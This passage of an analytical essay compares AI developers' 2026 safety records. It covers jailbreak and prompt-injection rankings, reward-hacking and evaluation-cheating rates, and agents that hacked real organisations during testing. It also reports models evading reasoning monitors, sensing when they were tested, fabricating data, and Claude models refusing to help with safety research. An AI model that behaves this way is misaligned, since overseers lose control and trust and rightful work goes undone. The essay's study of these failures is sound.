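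Strong safeguards at two companies do less for the public than the table suggests, because an attacker can switch models. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and 25 start with each of the four models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse everyone, while the other two, which have weak safeguards, help everyone. If nobody tries a second model, 50 people get help. If four in five of those refused switch to one of the other two models, 90 people get help.

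Rankings also go out of date quickly. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI admits that the models became worse at resisting jailbreaks during development. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse, which Zvi thinks only partly solved the problem. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore may not hold for later models.

### Different attacks, different rankings

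Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places, iAfrica reports.

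Google does much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, the best result on the tracker, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Google's results are mixed partly because Flash is its cheaper line of models and Argon is its flagship, so comparing Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra is unfair to Google.

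Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and he chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. An OpenAI model has the lowest reward-hacking rate. That result may be unrelated to Kolter's roles, and Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 of the benchmarks, did very badly on prompt injection. Still, a tester with no ties to any developer should repeat the comparison.

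Other rankings place xAI higher. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 points, ahead of GPT-5.4 (93.21) and Claude Opus 5 (93.05), but gaps this small hardly matter. 0DIN, which tests models with exploits that researchers have already validated, broke GPT-5.4 in 492 of 1,385 attempts and Grok 4.20 in 465, a difference of two percentage points that chance could easily explain.

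GPT-5.4 is the riskiest model on 0DIN's list, but it was one of the safest of the 15 closed models Cisco tested. Single-message attacks worked on it 2.74% of the time in Cisco's tests, compared with 36% in 0DIN's. Both figures may be accurate, since a model can resist most crude attacks and still fail against a collection of proven ones.

Cisco's results also depended heavily on whether attackers could continue over several messages. When they could, the success rate rose to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. These figures support an argument that Anthropic, according to Kumari, made in a November research paper, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real conversations. Cisco also found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode was associated with a drop of almost 45 percentage points in the success rate of multi-message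 attacks, so two xAI customers could have had very different levels of protection from the same model.

No developer has solved prompt injection. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with British and American government testers, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The competition paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it is only partly independent of the companies whose models it assesses.

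#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models generally did worst on Gray Swan's tracker. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai were also among the worst for reward hacking.

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to rely on the good behaviour the developer trained into it, and a criminal can remove even that. FAR.AI included no open-weight models, so its figures cover only the part of the market where safeguards are hardest to remove.

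This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A strong filter on a closed model may therefore keep a hacking ability from criminals for only about half a year, though defenders can fix a lot of software in that time.

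### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI has published several comparisons of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the results don't consistently favor either developer. In July 2026 it examined how often five models cheated on hacking exercises, defining cheating as breaking the rules or going beyond the task. All five tried to cheat, but Anthropic's Claude models did so less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% for Mythos Preview and 9.1% for Opus 4.7, compared with 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

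More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that how a developer trains a model has a substantial effect on how often it cheats, which is a reason to give Anthropic some credit for its models' lower rates. But AISI's automated monitor reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, so the monitor may have missed more of Claude's cheating. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating but only 65% of Opus 4.7's, the true rate would be 14% for both.

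#### The 122 runs

A week after publishing the cheating results, AISI discovered that agents in another hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

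| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved 17 times and GPT-5.6 Sol twice. A model that AISI runs more often has more chances to misbehave, but the two models had similar numbers of runs, so adjusting for this changes little. Mythos 5 took about 0.4 such actions per run and Sol about 0.06.

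AISI still learned less about the two models than the figures suggest. Most of the 19 actions came from one long-running agent, so it is better to compare the number of affected runs. If the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and Sol had been independent, a split this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would have occurred by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine affected runs provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

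The AISI exercise compared two models in unusual conditions, rather than two companies' safety practices. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and errors in the set-up had made some tasks harder than intended. With the filters off, the exercise couldn't show which company has better filters, or which would be quicker to notice the behaviour and ban the account responsible. It does suggest that Mythos 5 depends more on filters and account monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much "outside of the specific settings" of a test.

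Anthropic's models thus had the lowest rates in one AISI study and by far the highest in another that month. Other AISI results are no clearer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed case in which any of four frontier models sabotaged safety research, although two Claude models often refused to help with it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that in AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The test measures how much damage a model could do without safeguards, so the result makes good safeguards more urgent but doesn't show whether OpenAI has them. AISI again made a set-up mistake, this time giving the models more access than it intended, but it kept them off the internet.

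### The incidents of 2026

The four largest American developers all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic began looking for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed its own. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had got into real systems, at three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates these incidents to between April and July. Anthropic says it started the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations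 on 27 July. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account, and the other two had not noticed anything.

| Company | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it told those affected | When it told the public | Whether the press forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already found the break-in | 21 July | No, but the victim had already gone public |
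| Anthropic | April to July | 24 July | 27 July, except for one organisation it couldn't reach | 30 July | No; OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Yes, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August | Unclear |

How long a company takes to discover an incident reflects its monitoring, and how long it then takes to disclose it reflects its willingness to tell people. Anthropic's monitoring was poor, since it missed some of its incidents for up to three months and might never have found them without OpenAI's disclosure. But it disclosed them promptly, publishing within a week of discovery even though nobody else had detected the break-ins. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the announcement came just days after OpenAI's, when admitting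 to a similar problem was less embarrassing than it would have been in June.

OpenAI disclosed the incident the day after it identified its agents, but it could hardly have kept it secret once Hugging Face was investigating. Google's case looks worse on the known facts. Either it learned about the break-ins in May and kept them from the public for more than three months, or it learned only in September because its monitoring had missed them for that long. Google could settle which is true by publishing the dates.

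AISI is a useful comparison because it made the same kind of mistake but sells no product. The unsanctioned activity in its exercise began on 25 July. Its security team noticed on 28 July and stopped it within an hour. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosts the software project, before disclosing the incident publicly on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester came forward the same day. AISI admitted that it had no live monitoring of the exercise and had been too slow to reconsider giving such capable models internet access.

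### Grok's sexualised images

Developers differ on more ordinary harms too. From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

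xAI's product decisions made this more likely. The company had advertised a "spicy" mode for adult content the year before, and it had built Grok into a social network, where anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with an altered version. People had also persuaded Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in photographs into bikinis, Wired reported in December 2025, but nothing on the scale of Grok's images came to light at either company. Blocking sexual images of children requires no scientific breakthrough, so this failure is good evidence that xAI took less care.

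Anthropic's clean record here is weak evidence of safer practices, because Claude had no image generator. A fairer comparison is how chatbots respond to vulnerable people. iAfrica reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. No similar case against Anthropic is as well known, but ChatGPT has far more users, and Opus 4 was among the models most likely to encourage delusions in the 2025 exercise.

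Outsiders could count Grok's images because so many were public posts on X, but they could not have counted private ChatGPT conversations the same way.

### Detection bias

Incident counts make companies that monitor badly look safer, because a company can report only what it finds. A company that finds 80% of its 10 incidents reports 8, while a company that finds 20% of its 20 incidents reports 4.

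Dividing each count by the share of incidents the company finds gives the right answer: 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 and 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. Unfortunately, no company knows what share it finds. An outside evaluator who searched the same records independently could help to estimate it, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

total incidents ≈ company's count × evaluator's count ÷ number that both found

Suppose the evaluator finds half of all incidents at each company. At the first company, the evaluator finds five, including four of the eight the company found, so the estimated total is 8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10. At the second, the evaluator finds ten, including two of the four the company found, so the estimated total is 4 × 10 ÷ 2 = 20. The method underestimates the total if the company and the evaluator miss the same well-hidden incidents. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could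 try this method if they got access to the full records.

This bias probably affects the 2026 incident record a good deal, since a company that doesn't disclose its failures will have fewer on record. Anthropic's three cases became public only because it searched more than 141,000 runs. OpenAI says it has widened its monitoring since the Hugging Face attack, so it should find incidents it would have missed in June. It has also disclosed smaller failures voluntarily, such as an agent that made up data and another that put files on the internet without permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*.

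The bias could also get worse as models improve, so a company's incident count could fall even as the actual number of incidents rose. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

The incidents show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each lost control of a model, including the three that lead the scorecards. The counts can't show which of the four is most likely to do so. xAI and the Chinese developers are missing from the table, which may mean only that nobody has searched their records. xAI's records would be worth searching because of Grok 4.7's rate of reward hacking.

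FAR.AI's results don't have this problem, because FAR.AI launched the attacks itself and knew how many had worked. They support the claim that, in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI protected their models against deliberate misuse far better than xAI and Google. No comparable evidence supports ranking Anthropic above OpenAI, since each has outperformed the other in some tests and both had agents break into real systems that summer.

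## Whether a more careful developer changes its rivals and the law

By July 2026, Google and xAI had both published safety frameworks, a kind of document that Anthropic introduced, but neither had matched Anthropic's filters, and an attacker could break the safeguards on either company's model for less than $300. Supporters of a careful developer and the "clean coal" critics can both accept that Anthropic's own models do less harm, but they disagree about its effect on everyone else, especially how much rivals copy it. In the earlier break-even example, industry growth of 14% would cancel the benefit if rivals copied none of the improvement, but it would take 35% growth if they copied half.

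### How safety frameworks spread

| Date | Developer | What it published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked leading developers for their safety policies that autumn |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul summit began four days later |
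| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | A joint promise to write frameworks | Britain and South Korea arranged the promise |
| February 2025 | Meta, and xAI in draft | Frameworks | The deadline from Seoul fell at that month's Paris summit |
| August 2025 | xAI | Final framework | European duties on general-purpose models had just begun |

Anthropic published its policy first, but the dates suggest that the other companies were responding to pressure from governments more than copying Anthropic. Meta and xAI waited 17 months after Anthropic's policy, then published within about a week of each other as the deadline arrived. A company that wanted to look as responsible as Anthropic had no reason to wait that long. Even OpenAI, which followed Anthropic within three months, had told the British government in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy. Governments had also been asking for commitments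 before Anthropic published anything. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists seven companies that signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

A deadline wasn't enough by itself, since Mistral and Z.ai made the promise in Seoul and never kept it.

Shared staff and advisers are a third explanation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic thanked it when publishing the first one. METR grew out of an organisation that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked with several of Anthropic's future founders. If Anthropic had never existed, METR would probably have taken the idea to OpenAI.

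Anthropic's influence on frameworks may therefore have worked mostly through governments. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and to hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic had already agreed to do something similar, and governments can more easily ask companies for a commitment that one of them has already made.

The spread of safeguards against biological weapons is better evidence of a race to the top, because those safeguards directly affect what a model will do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. OpenAI took the same precaution with a new agent in July, and xAI described filters for biology and chemistry in August. But the companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and OpenAI had warned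 in June that its next models might need these safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest that xAI's filters were less effective than its rivals'.

Influence can also start with Anthropic's rivals. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year later, Anthropic had published its policy too. No rival, however, has copied Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

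### Recruits who carry the message

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". In his November essay, he claimed that the recruiting tactic he had described for interpretability also works for other responsible practices. He said that after a few recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

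The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and developers compete hard for them. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, and job candidates at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of. Zvi worries that rivals could get a false impression of what matters to recruits, although he thinks the effects are usually good.

Interpretability, Amodei's favourite example, is also less clear than he suggests. Chris Olah led this work at Google and OpenAI before leading it at Anthropic, so both companies had studied the insides of models before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's influence is easier to trace in research methods. In October 2023, it published a way of separating a small model's internal activity into features that people could understand, and by the following July OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied similar methods to much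 larger models. But another group of researchers had published much the same idea a few weeks before Anthropic, so the method would probably have spread anyway.

Zvi's more serious objection is that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He doesn't think its safety practices are good enough to justify this, and he points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Anthropic could answer that recruits and journalists pay more attention to the leaders, which is probably true, but that is a reason to stay near the front rather than to get ahead.

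### The embedded-evaluator pledge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to work inside the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report incidents, and examine models during training.

This was the first step of a three-part plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is for governments to seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the evaluators.

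Altman matched the promise the same day. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, a repost of a Guardian article, he called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same." Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised the essay, but neither promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back what they developed.

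#### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was odd. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with, and agreed to pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report could hurt Accenture's own sales, though the firm might still do careful work.

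METR is a more convincing choice. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

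Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only the top one resembles what it promised. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

#### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and they are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

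| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Anthropic promised permanent access for evaluators | Four months |
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions that OpenAI agrees to |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems |
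| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of the evidence |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. They can't publish important information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they find other proof. But Apollo can tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on its work, a protection it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI also agreed not to request redactions just because a finding was unfavourable.

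The other three agreements are even narrower. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will examine one large training run, although it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices, which was the main purpose of the original idea.

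Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. They may hold a grudge, but they know how the company handles outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched auditors bargain over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

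#### Why OpenAI followed

OpenAI's reply within a day is the clearest case of a rival copying an Anthropic promise, but OpenAI had other reasons to admit evaluators. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had signed with Trump in late September. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which is stronger than what OpenAI wrote. But the pressure was real, since California had sued the company that same week over its loss of control of AI agents.

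Evaluators were also gaining access before Amodei's essay. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers had provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored the models. After the attack on Hugging Face, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because the attack happened much earlier in development. OpenAI would probably have offered evaluators more in 2026 even without Anthropic's example, but perhaps not so soon.

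### How Anthropic may speed up the race

Anthropic may have helped start the commercial race. Amodei says he held back the first Claude in 2022 partly to avoid starting one. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI even without releasing its chatbot. However, OpenAI already had the underlying model and might have released a chatbot soon anyway.

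Rivals have also copied Anthropic's products, sometimes faster than its safety practices. In February 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI released a similar tool seven weeks later, and Google did so after four months. After Anthropic published its safety framework, they had taken three and eight months to follow with their own. These examples fit the prediction that competitors first copy what earns money, but two examples can't establish a general rule, and other companies were already building coding agents.

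Anthropic's reputation may also draw people who worry about AI into building it. Its reputation for safety drew Coxon, for example, from OpenAI to work on pretraining. His move alone didn't add a worker to the industry. The wider effect depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If 100 cautious engineers joined and 80 would have gone to other frontier developers, Anthropic added 20 people to frontier development and may have put the other 80 somewhere safer. It would have added 80 people if only 20 of the engineers would have gone to rivals.

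One early investor has argued that Anthropic would have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation, although having investors who cared about safety may have helped it recruit. Another person declined to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans.

Weaker safety terms may have spread in the same way as the frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception it could use if a rival was reckless. Google DeepMind and Meta published terms that depended partly on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. If Anthropic deserves credit for the spread of frameworks because it came first, the same reasoning makes it partly responsible for the loopholes. However, the companies might have arrived at both the frameworks and the weaker terms separately because they faced the same competition.

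### Positions on laws

A law can make rivals adopt a precaution whether or not they admire the company that started it, so a careful developer might do more good by supporting strong laws than by setting an example. The largest American developers have taken these positions:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Asked for weaker terms, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
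| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed before it passed | Didn't endorse; wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Didn't endorse; a trade group it belongs to opposed it | Didn't endorse; welcomed it after it became law |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it |
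| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | Supported | A trade group it belongs to opposed it | Unclear |
| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Supports | Opposes | At odds with Anthropic | Unclear |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws | Opposed a ten-year ban in 2025; drafted a bill in 2026 that would override some state laws | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025 | Asked for federal pre-emption in 2025 | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |

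SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic persuaded the bill's sponsor to remove a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, then gave the bill qualified support. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely much more on disclosure. So the biggest developers have become friendlier to regulation partly because legislators have asked for less.

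Illinois went further by requiring outside audits, and OpenAI supported that law too. SoylentNews reports that OpenAI was promoting similar laws elsewhere, apparently to avoid very different rules in each state.

Musk supported SB 1047, but in 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral's chief executive joined other European businesses in asking for a two-year delay to the law behind the code. The leading Chinese developers haven't signed the code, although China's own rules already bind them.

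#### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts proposal divides the companies more than SB 315 did. The state Senate announced on 23 July that it had approved the proposal as part of a much larger bill (Massachusetts Senate, 2026, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*). Outside evaluators would review each leading developer's frontier models at least once every 120 days for risks of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion of property damage (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Their findings would be public.

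The yearly Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, whereas evaluators under the Massachusetts proposal would judge for themselves how dangerous a model is. The evaluators still couldn't stop a release, because the proposal doesn't let the state use their findings to halt development.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI's Donnie Fowler told Ryan that, compared with Illinois's approach, it was like dismantling a car's engine instead of checking its brake lights. OpenAI also warned that frequent reviews could delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. That concern is fair if a review holds up an urgent release, but the proposal doesn't let the state block a release. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* also places Google on the opposite side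 from Anthropic.

The state's House and governor had yet to agree when Ryan reported in August. At an Axios event in October, Barry Finegold, the proposal's main supporter in the Senate, argued that regulation should be a federal priority but states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). A photograph of the event shows Anthropic's logo beside Axios's, so Anthropic was probably a sponsor.

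#### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's private lobbying has been more cautious than its support for Massachusetts suggests. In October, Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

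The government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, so the restriction on other agencies might have protected the company from another suspension. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written, also in June, that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law."

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers. But he thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted any pre-emption to be narrow and would revise the text to leave states a larger role. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable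 and Troubling* that a company's first draft matters because compromise starts from it. In his November essay, Amodei moved away from the draft by opposing broad pre-emption.

OpenAI had also been flexible about federal legislation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI favoured a framework from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, and was open to a Senate proposal. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors. It would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan's original draft included three years of pre-emption.

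The bill has since become stricter, mainly for reasons unrelated to either company. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. She also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei has warned about such systems, but the election probably influenced her bill more than his essay did.

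### Lobbying, money and the charge of self-interest

A company can publicly support a law while its lobbyists work to weaken it, so disclosed spending and leaked documents are better evidence of its position. In 2023, Time published a document in which OpenAI argued to European officials for lighter regulation of general-purpose models, at a time when Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 and its leaked federal draft raise the same doubt about its public statements.

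Federal disclosures record how much companies spend on lobbying but little about what they ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending roughly $3 million in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects. Relative to its size, Anthropic therefore spends much more on lobbying than its public reputation might suggest, but it isn't outspending the industry.

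Election spending separates the companies more clearly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws, has raised more than $100 million. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so it isn't OpenAI's spending, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's support for some state AI laws. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups, and *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, reports that Google and Meta started one together for California.

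Transformer argues that Anthropic has asked for too little. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that very powerful AI could be a year or two away, but he wanted lawmakers to begin with transparency and add stricter rules later. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a transparency law. If stricter rules took as long, they would arrive after the danger Amodei described. His later proposals are stronger, which partly answers the criticism, but they came after a summer of incidents had made stricter rules more popular.

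David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposite charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said would hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competition.

The charge is weak for start-ups because, as Amodei replied, SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from its strictest duties. Anthropic's federal framework would also exempt small companies, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

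The charge is more plausible for companies just above those limits. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual sales, but only about 0.03% for Anthropic at its recent rate of sales. Anthropic already employs people to write risk reports and work with evaluators, so rules requiring this work would burden a less prepared rival more.

This doesn't prove a selfish motive, because a company that sincerely believed in outside evaluation would also adopt it first and then ask lawmakers to require it of everyone. Support for a rule that hurts Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days after a large jump in ability is the closest to such a rule, since it would delay whichever company had the best new model. Anthropic could strengthen its case by lobbying for that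 rule as hard as it lobbied over SB 1047.

### The planned standards body

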